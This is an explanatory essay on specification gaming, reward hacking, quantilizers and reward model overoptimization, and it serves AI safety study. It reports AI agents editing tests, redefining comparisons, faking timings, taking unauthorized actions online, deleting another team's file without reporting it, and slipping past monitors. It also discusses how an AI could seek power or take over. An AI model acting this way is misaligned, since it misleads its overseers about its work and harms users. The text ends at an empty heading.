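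A long job doesn't require every worker on it to have a long horizon. A bricklayer can spend a year on a building while an architect inspects each day's work, and MONA divides labor in much the same way. This requires someone who can judge each day's work, and the November tests suggest that AI overseers would struggle where the judgment is hardest. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers who can't judge the steps will be tempted to reward final results instead, which restores the long horizon. Rewarding final results is also difficult when success is vague or takes years to confirm.

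### Systems that want only this episode's reward

Training on short episodes might produce a system that seeks only its reward for the current one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains why such a system might lack ambition. Developers can easily give it nearly all the reward it seeks, so it has little need to overthrow anyone. Its copies also share no goal, since each seeks its own reward, and one would readily report another if that increased its own reward. A takeover probably won't fit into an episode that allows only a few actions.

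The danger returns if a system becomes capable enough to take over within an episode. It might then seize control to make sure it gets even a modest reward, just as a system with a million paperclips might seize computers to check the count. If a small reward is enough to satisfy a system, people who want power, or other AI systems, could offer it that reward in exchange for help.

An AI with short-term aims might also acquire long-term ones. Redwood Research suggests that one copy could pick up a long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and then pass the goal on to other copies through shared notes or memory. This would need to happen only once. Redwood calls this analysis speculative, and its closest real example is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. That case suggests that a persona can spread, but it is little evidence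 that long-term goals would.

A short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn by predicting one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step tricks, but a model might still pursue them because of a lasting character its developers gave it by other means.

A system also doesn't need long-term aims to misuse power it already has. Suppose a company gives a short-sighted agent control of its servers, accounts and payments so that it can do its job. The agent had no reason to spend 20 steps acquiring that control, but now it has it. If misusing it would raise the agent's reward at the next step, the agent has a reason to do so even with the shortest horizon.

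## Whether a task can be kept within its intended boundaries

A limit on amount, time or resources helps only if the system keeps to the task its designer intended. The designer specifies a domain, such as the settings of a chip or the files an agent may edit, and expects each option to have certain effects. But a search that tries options in practice ranks them by their actual effects, including any the designer didn't know about. The optimizer can therefore search a much larger domain than the one the designer specified.

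### Circuits that used the laboratory

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The intended domain was a grid of 100 logic cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip, with 1,800 bits setting the cells' functions and connections. The program started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, fed the circuit ten bursts of tone, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. It then bred the next 50 strings, mostly from the higher-scoring ones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

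Thompson then held cells' outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked, to find out which cells mattered. Only 32 of the 100 mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet holding it constant made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An unconnected cell has no effect in a logic diagram, but the search tested circuits on a physical chip, where such a cell could still affect performance.

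Thompson had wanted something like this, and left out the usual design rules so that the search could use any physical property of the chip. The resulting circuit needed remarkably few parts, but it depended on conditions nobody had put in the objective. The chip had stayed within 5°C of about 31°C during the search, and the circuit made errors when Thompson warmed it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%, although 100 more generations restored perfect performance. As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages.

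One boundary did hold, because the chip's internal connections run in only one direction and so no setting of the bits could damage it. Nobody had to understand the evolved circuit to guarantee this.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, here at 25 kHz. The search was meant to cover only the ways of connecting ten transistors. Preliminary trials confirmed that an oscillator was extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Those signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to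 earn a good score.

Layzell had foreseen one unwanted signal, the 50 Hz hum of mains electricity in the United Kingdom, so the score gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below. That rule didn't exclude signals from the computers, and the radios were discovered only with an oscilloscope. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope itself as a path to ground and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

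### Loopholes in simulators

A simulated circuit can't pick up signals from a real computer, because whoever writes the simulation decides which influences it includes. But simulators, like other programs, have errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of researchers' stories about such errors. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps a public list of similar cases, which she calls specification gaming. The table gives some of the best-known cases from both collections.

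| Objective | Intended domain | Route to a high score | A way to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that move fast | Ways of walking | Grow tall and fall over | Let bodies settle before timing them |
| A repaired program whose output matches stored answers | Edits to the program | Delete the stored answers, which the scorer counted as a match | Keep the answers out of the program's reach |
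| Stopping a simulated aircraft gently | Braking settings | Brake with so much force that the number overflowed and read as almost zero | Reject impossible values |
| A red block whose underside is high off the table | Ways of stacking it on another block | Turn it upside down | Score the finished stack |

Each loophole was easy to repair once somebody noticed it, but a repair can also change what the search finds next. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates eventually rose anyway, because organisms had evolved that did not reproduce when they received the test environment's particular inputs. Ofria then made the test's inputs resemble those of the main environment, but organisms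 evolved that reproduced faster only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

None of these searches contained any information about what the researchers wanted beyond the score. A better informed system might therefore avoid such loopholes.

### Coding agents and their tests

Today's language models can usually describe what a user wants, but some have cheated anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast routine for a calculation. The task was meant to cover only programs that do the calculation. o3 instead wrote a program that returned the correct answer from the scorer's memory and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

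o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of METR's tasks and more than 43 times as often, so in roughly 30% of runs, on another. In the second set, the model could see the entire scoring function, which may have made the loopholes easier to find and also suggested looking for them. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, though METR acknowledges that the scenario looked contrived. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a comparable way, even though it paid people for high scores.

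Cheating is hard to count with ordinary coding tests, because a program can pass them with or without it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by making the tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. A correct program fails that test, so passing it requires cheating. The simplest cheats edit the test or add a line to the program that treats 7 as a special case. More elaborate ones redefine "equals" so that every comparison succeeds, or count how often the tests have called a function and change its output accordingly.

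Zhong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 coding tasks in which one test was wrong, so the model could only cheat or admit failure. It cheated on 76% of tasks in large, real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. No task could be passed honestly, so these figures don't measure how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work.

Several changes reduced the cheating. The results in this table come from tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

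| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, large projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3, large projects | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop if a test was faulty and explain the problem. This may be why they worked better than METR's instructions, which told o3 what not to do without giving it an alternative. The option to stop had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

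Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks because they use tests to find their mistakes. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored the lost performance. It also prevented them from editing the tests, which was how the Claude models mostly cheated, but they could still write special cases for the tests or redefine comparisons.

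### What tests found in 2026

Newer models still cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has agents look for a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, under rules about what they may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The US standards agency NIST calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination", because the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reports that in some of the UK tests, agents went beyond the test environment and took unauthorized actions online.

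Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention it. This is a problem for automatic monitors, which depend heavily on that reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, discuss a monitor that reads records of agents at work, set so that it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. It caught 62% of the cheats when it could read the agents' reasoning and 44% when it saw only their actions. A far cheaper monitor that Belenky and colleagues built caught 83% with the reasoning, but a version trained without it caught only 23%. (Researchers had prompted these agents to cheat, so the records can't show how often agents do so unprompted.)

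Agents that work together can also learn shortcuts from each other, so a side channel found by one agent can spread through a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one.

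The widest comparison of current models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise, and Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Errors of that size could not explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

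In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The task was short and its target was limited, but the agent met the target by harming another team. Drexler's penalty for side effects would have to cover this kind of harm.

### Predictions that change the data

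A forecasting program can affect its own score without editing a file, as the shop's sales forecast did when the manager ordered stock to match it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary curve fitting looks for the model θ with the lowest average error on a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that arise when people use model θ, so the average error becomes

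PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is an observation and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on it. Because D depends on θ, changing θ can reduce the error either by improving the predictions or by changing the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is measured on the data that its own use produces.

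Suppose the shop's customers want either 4 or 8 units each week, with equal probability, and the manager again orders exactly as many as the program forecasts. The records show sales, and the shop can't sell more than it has. The program starts with a forecast of 6, the true average demand. Every few months, it refits its forecast to the average weekly sales over those months.

| Forecast | Sales in a slow or busy week | Average sales | Average squared error | Average unmet demand |
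|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 or 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 4 or 4.5 | 4.25 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 4 (the limit) | 4 or 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Each forecast is the best fit to the latest data, and the error shrinks every time, but the shop turns away more and more customers. The process stops at 4, because a forecast of 4 leads to sales of exactly 4.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable error measures, repeated refitting settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. With squared error, average sales must change by less than one unit for each unit of change in the forecast. When the forecast is between 4 and 8, they change by half a unit, so each refit halves the forecast's distance from 4. If sales rose by 1.5 units for each extra unit of forecast, each refit would move the forecast further from any stable point. The theorem guarantees only that the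 model settles, and the point where it settles in the shop isn't good for anyone.

The program has no incentive to reduce sales. Each refit takes the data as given, and the drift comes from the loop. An incentive appears only if someone chooses among forecasts by the error measured after the manager has acted, since every forecast from 0 to 4 then has zero error.

Companies can create such an incentive by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that adding an outer layer of learning, which adjusts how the inner systems learn, can lead systems to improve their scores by changing the distribution of their own inputs. This can happen even if the inner systems aim only for immediate reward. In a simulation of a content recommender, strong outer learners improved performance this way.

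Suppose a company runs several recommenders, each with its own group of users, and every month copies the one that best predicts clicks. Users initially choose sports over news 60% of the time. A recommender that leaves their tastes alone can predict 60% of their choices by always guessing sports. Another happens to show so much sport that its users come to choose it 80% of the time, so it can predict 80% of their choices the same way. The company will copy the second, even though nobody trained it to change people's tastes. Krueger and colleagues propose moving learning systems between environments during training (here, between groups of users), so that a recommender doesn't benefit from users it has changed. In their experiments, systems that had exploited the effect stopped doing so.

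Fitting a curve can therefore do harm once people act on the result and their actions affect later data, even if nobody selects models by their scores after deployment. The predictor Bengio and colleagues propose avoids that selection, but it may learn from later observations, so it could still drift as the shop's forecast did.

### Why most of the shortcuts are cheap

The tasks that produced the radio, the deleted answers and the edited tests were all narrow and short, so a small target and an early deadline don't keep a search within its intended domain. This is a problem for anyone who relies only on a task's written limits. Drexler's approach can still work if the limits are physical or the score comes from somewhere the system can't reach, like the clean outside copy that stopped the tampering in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment.

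Very few of these cases involve gathering resources, because the tasks give agents little reason to do so. A coding agent gets the maximum score once every test passes, and editing a test takes a few keystrokes. Renting a hundred servers would take longer and wouldn't raise the score. Most evaluations also give the agent a fixed budget. These cases therefore fit the view that the danger lies in imperfect measures, but they can't refute Omohundro's or Bostrom's arguments, which concern objectives where more resources keep raising the score.

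Reports from ordinary users show a similar pattern, though they are rough evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them by type and severity. About 79% described negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% described severe harm. Destructive actions made up 17% of the reports and unauthorized access 7%. The site has no category for gathering resources, so its figures can't rule out that agents did this.

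Of the behaviors on record, unauthorized access comes closest to seizing a resource, because access to one system can help an agent do many other things. So far, agents seem mostly to have used it to finish the task at hand. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, as it stood in June 2026, included some incidents that came close in severity to what an agent would need to run without its owner's permission. According to the catalogue, surviving a determined effort to shut them down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. This record reflects both what agents could do at the time and what they tended to do, and only the evidence about their tendencies is reassuring about more capable systems.

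### Stronger search and better training

A system that makes enough random attempts is likely to find a side channel, even if few attempts use one. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 cheats through a side channel and scores higher than any honest answer, and the system submits its highest-scoring attempt. With one attempt, the chance of submitting a cheat is 0.1%. With 100 attempts it is about 10%, with 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is practically certain. If training makes the cheat a thousand times rarer, the chance with 10,000 attempts falls to about 1%, but a million attempts bring it back to 63%. Training lowers the chance of a cheat and search raises it, so the outcome depends on which improves faster.

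Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cautions that a wider search isn't always more vulnerable. It may reach options that the scorer scores correctly, while a tiny change may be enough to exploit an error close to where the system started. In one of Wahi's examples, an edit to a system's written instructions had the system use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. Its pass rate with that judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it became no more precise at identifying defects.

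Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In ImpossibleBench, they generally did, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. A year later, AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and concluded that how developers train a model has a large effect. Gray Swan's results were similar, with some of the most capable models available cheating least. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. A more capable model can find more side channels, but training can evidently make it much less likely to use them.

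However, a low measured rate may partly reflect cheats that testers miss. Suppose an agent cheats blatantly in 8% of runs and subtly in another 2%, and a monitor catches 90% of the blatant cheats and 10% of the subtle ones. The measured rate is 7.4%. Developers then penalize every cheat the monitor catches, and the agent now cheats blatantly in 0.5% of runs and subtly in another 4%. The measured rate drops to under 1%, but the true rate falls only from 10% to 4.5%. This example is invented, but METR cites experiments in which models trained strongly against a monitor learned to get around it, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to pass the test. METR suggests using a monitor to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring function, without penalizing the model for what the monitor catches.

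Testers can miss fewer cheats by planting the loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into ordinary computer tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. It also varies how much the instructions reveal about the planted loophole, to test whether a general warning protects against exploits that its writer didn't foresee. Those exploits are harder to prevent, because a designer who can lock the test file and screen out the mains hum may not think of the computer across the room.

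## Whether aiming for good enough is safer than aiming for the best

Designers who can't find every side channel might still keep a system away from most of them by having it optimize the same objective less strongly. In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon described creatures that take an option that meets their needs instead of looking for the best one. This is called satisficing, and people do it when they eat at a decent restaurant without comparing every restaurant in town.

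Satisficing seems to solve the problem of endless checking. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong considers a system that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected total is nine, so it has no reason to make more or to recount the ones it has.

### Plans above the bar

However, a bar excludes only the plans that fall below it. The table gives some invented plans for the nine-paperclip system.

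| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected score if paperclips beyond 9 don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Make 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million, otherwise none | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Seize the world's industry: 99% chance of a trillion, otherwise none | 990 billion | 8.9 |

A satisficer with a bar of nine expected paperclips can accept any of these plans, even the third, which almost always produces nothing. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested ignoring paperclips beyond the ninth before taking the average, as in the right-hand column. The best plan is then to make nine for certain. But a system that maximizes this capped score is still a maximizer, and it can go back to recounting its paperclips.

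Armstrong's main objection is that a satisficer could meet its bar by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer never passes up a better plan, so its expected score should be at least as high as a satisficer's. If a satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its bar, it can therefore also meet the bar by becoming a maximizer and working out the details afterward. For a system that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out the original plan. The satisficer could also build a separate maximizer, which might keep optimizing after the bar was met.

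In one commenter's example, becoming a maximizer is the only way to reach the bar. Sally, who needs nine expected paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. She therefore has to change before the coin lands. (This problem disappears if she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, since she can simply plan to refuse the first offer.)

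Most satisficers aren't in Sally's position. If an ordinary plan already meets its threshold, a satisficer has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong replies that becoming one would also meet the threshold, so nothing rules it out. That is a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests, because it shows only that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer.

What a satisficer does depends on how it searches and breaks ties. A program that first considers familiar plans that use few resources will probably find a normal way to make nine paperclips and stop there. If the first plan it considers is to hand the job to the most powerful optimizer available, it will do that instead. The target matters as well. If the target is a billion paperclips by tomorrow, no ordinary plan meets it, and a satisficer that keeps searching can stop only at an extreme one.

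Choosing at random among acceptable outcomes doesn't make a satisficer safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier power-seeking theorem to satisficers that choose this way. In its example, Pac-Man can end up eaten by a ghost, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a maximizer stays alive in four of them. A satisficer that accepts any score of at least 3 always stays alive in the two cases where being eaten scores 0. In the other four, being eaten is one of two acceptable outcomes, so it stays alive half the time. On average it survives two thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer.

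This happens because more of the outcomes involve staying alive, so a random choice is more likely to pick one of them. The same tendency appears even in agents that try to get the lowest possible score. The result has the same weaknesses as the original counting argument, including its dependence on how finely the outcomes are divided. It also assumes that the system is equally likely to choose any acceptable outcome, whereas designers could make it favor the ones that people might ordinarily choose.

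### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a 2016 paper on quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a trusted range, which gives each option a probability. This could be the chance that a person doing the job would pick it.
2. Rank the options by expected score.
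3. Starting from the top, keep options until their trusted probabilities add up to a fraction q, such as 0.01.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the trusted probabilities that remain.

In this invented example, a paperclip company wants a production plan.

| Plan | Score | Trusted range | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 100 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
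| Retool the machines | 150 | 9.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Redesign the production line | 200 | 0.4999% | 49.99% | 0% |
| Seize other companies' factories | 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The seizure has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted range. The quantilizer raises that chance to one in ten thousand, while the maximizer always chooses the seizure. The quantilizer still does much better than usual, because it almost always either retools the machines or redesigns the line.

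The same limit applies to every option. Keeping only a fraction q of the range and scaling it back up to 100% can multiply an option's probability by at most 1/q. Write t(a) for the trusted probability of option a, P(a) for the quantilizer's probability and c(a) for the harm the option does, which is zero or more. Since P(a) is never above t(a)/q,

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ t(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing a plan from the trusted range. If the seizure does $1 billion of damage and the other plans do none, the expected damage is $1,000 for a plan drawn from the trusted range, $100,000 for the quantilizer and $1 billion for the maximizer.

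The inequality holds for any c, so designers don't have to know which options are harmful or how harmful they are. They only need to believe that the trusted range rarely does much harm. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a rule must keep each option's probability at or below t(a)/q, it gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-scoring options as much probability as that limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

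Quantilizers also partly answer Armstrong's objection. As MIRI puts it, building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If only one factory manager in a billion would hand the company over to an unrestrained maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so on each choice. This protection comes from the trusted range, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that a quantilizer whose range treats all outcomes equally has the same power-seeking tendency as a maximizer.

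### How the guarantee weakens

A small q brings back the risk. The next table assumes that the scores of options drawn from the trusted range follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that the harmful option has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn from that range and scores higher than everything else. The table gives the quantilizer's average score in standard deviations above the trusted average.

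| q | Average score | Chance of harm in one choice | Chance of harm in 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted range itself) | 0 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | Certain | Certain |

The first tenfold increase in risk raises the score by 1.8, the second raises it by only 0.9, and further increases raise it slowly. For scores like these, most of the benefit of optimizing comes at low risk, which favors stopping at a moderate q. If a few rare options are far better than everything else, as in drug discovery, a moderate q would give up much more.

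The right-hand column shows that risks add up over repeated choices. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far safer trusted range than one that gives advice once a week.

Harm that comes from a combination of choices is harder to prevent. Suppose a disaster takes six steps, each of which looks harmless and has a 1% chance under the trusted range, independently of the others. Someone choosing at random from the trusted range would take all six once in a trillion tries. If each step scores highest when it comes up, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time with q = 0.01 is certain to take all six. A quantilizer that chooses the whole six-step plan at once, with the same q, takes all six at most once in ten billion tries. But it also optimizes much less, because it selects once instead of six times. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games,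 and MIRI lists this as an open problem.

The actions in the trusted range have to be good as well as familiar. Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. Suppose a bank's traders cause $10 million of harm and $11 million of benefit a day on average. Copying them would produce a net benefit of $1 million a day on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could multiply the harm by as much as 100, but it might not multiply the benefit, because the score it uses to rank trades may not measure what makes them beneficial.

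Finally, someone has to supply the trusted range. People's past decisions are weak evidence of what they would do with abilities they have never had. Designers could train a model to imitate people, but its probabilities are hardest to check for rare disasters. If the model assigns the seizure a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the limit at q = 0.01 rises from 0.01% to 10%.

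### Experiments on optimization pressure

Developers already use something close to a quantilizer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers, and a reward model trained to predict what people prefer picks the highest-scoring one. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n, so its probability is at most n times what it would be if the language model wrote a single answer. Best-of-100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the language model as its trusted range.

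The classic measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

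The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original. Two formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results:

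| Answers to choose from | Divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Picking the answer that the proxy scores highest out of six achieves three quarters of the possible gain, and so does picking from 22,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

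When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger one didn't exploit the proxy much sooner. They warn against extrapolating from this, because neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They also cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who found that in some environments agents' behavior changed abruptly as they became more capable. A smooth curve for weak systems therefore doesn't guarantee a warning before a stronger one fails.

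The rise and fall also occurs in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of people's. Longer answers often win such comparisons without being better, so the researchers tried correcting for length. The correction didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

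### Other shapes of curve

Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Wahi summarizes, found four ways quality can change as optimization pressure increases in best-of-n and similar methods. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

An invented example shows how the order of the errors matters. A model gives an ordinary answer (true value 0.5) 90% of the time. In the first case, it gives an excellent answer (value 1) 9% of the time and a deceptive one (value 0) 1% of the time, and the proxy ranks the deceptive answer highest, the excellent one second and the ordinary one last. In the second case, the model gives the excellent answer 1% of the time and the deceptive one 9% of the time. The proxy correctly ranks the excellent answer highest but wrongly ranks the deceptive answer above the ordinary one.

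| Answers to choose from | Average value, proxy's favorite is deceptive | Average value, proxy's favorite is excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Choosing among 20 answers is the best policy in the middle column and the worst in the right-hand column, so mild optimization is not always the cautious choice. It can raise the probability of any particular harm only by a limited amount, but it can still lower average quality if the proxy's common mistakes are worse than its rare ones.

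The amount of human feedback also affects how much optimization is worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues model a policy trained on M comparisons that may diverge from its base model by at most K. They prove that its gain in true reward is at most proportional to the square root of K or of roughly log M, whichever is smaller. Once K passes log M, allowing more divergence doesn't raise this bound and risks overoptimizing the proxy. They recommend increasing K in line with log M.

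The gain grows slowly with data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward in experiments over that range, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and comparisons free of noise. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, so the data don't settle the exact formula, but both fit clearly better than formulas in which the gain grows much faster with M. The theorem limits the benefit of optimization pressure but doesn't cover how far quality falls when developers apply too much.

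### Penalties and early stopping

Developers who train with reinforcement learning usually limit optimization pressure by penalizing divergence from the base model or by stopping before the reward has finished rising. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods had much the same effect. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the base model, and the penalty only made that score level off sooner. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, which made the penalized model look better than it was. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

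The suitable limit on distance also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to reach the same score, so a limit that suits one method could be much too loose or too strict for another.

A divergence penalty gives weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. Divergence is an average over everything the model does, while a quantilizer limits every option separately. Suppose training raises the chance of a harmful action from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the relative chances of everything else alone. The divergence is only about 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may have a divergence of up to 4.6, yet it can't choose that action more than once in ten thousand times. A system can therefore stay very close to its base model on average and still be a hundred times as dangerous as a quantilizer that strays much further.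 (Errors with heavy tails defeat divergence penalties in the same way.)

To stop early, developers have to find the best point, which neither the proxy score nor Goldilocks' Law reveals. They can look for it by having people rate a sample of answers at intervals during training. If people rate 1,000 answers each time, they will probably notice a fall in general quality, but each sample has only about a 10% chance of including even one disaster of a kind that happens once in ten thousand answers.

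Developers can also update the measure during optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model between rounds, would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. If it works, developers can optimize harder for the same loss of quality, but they need more human feedback.

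### What restraint costs developers

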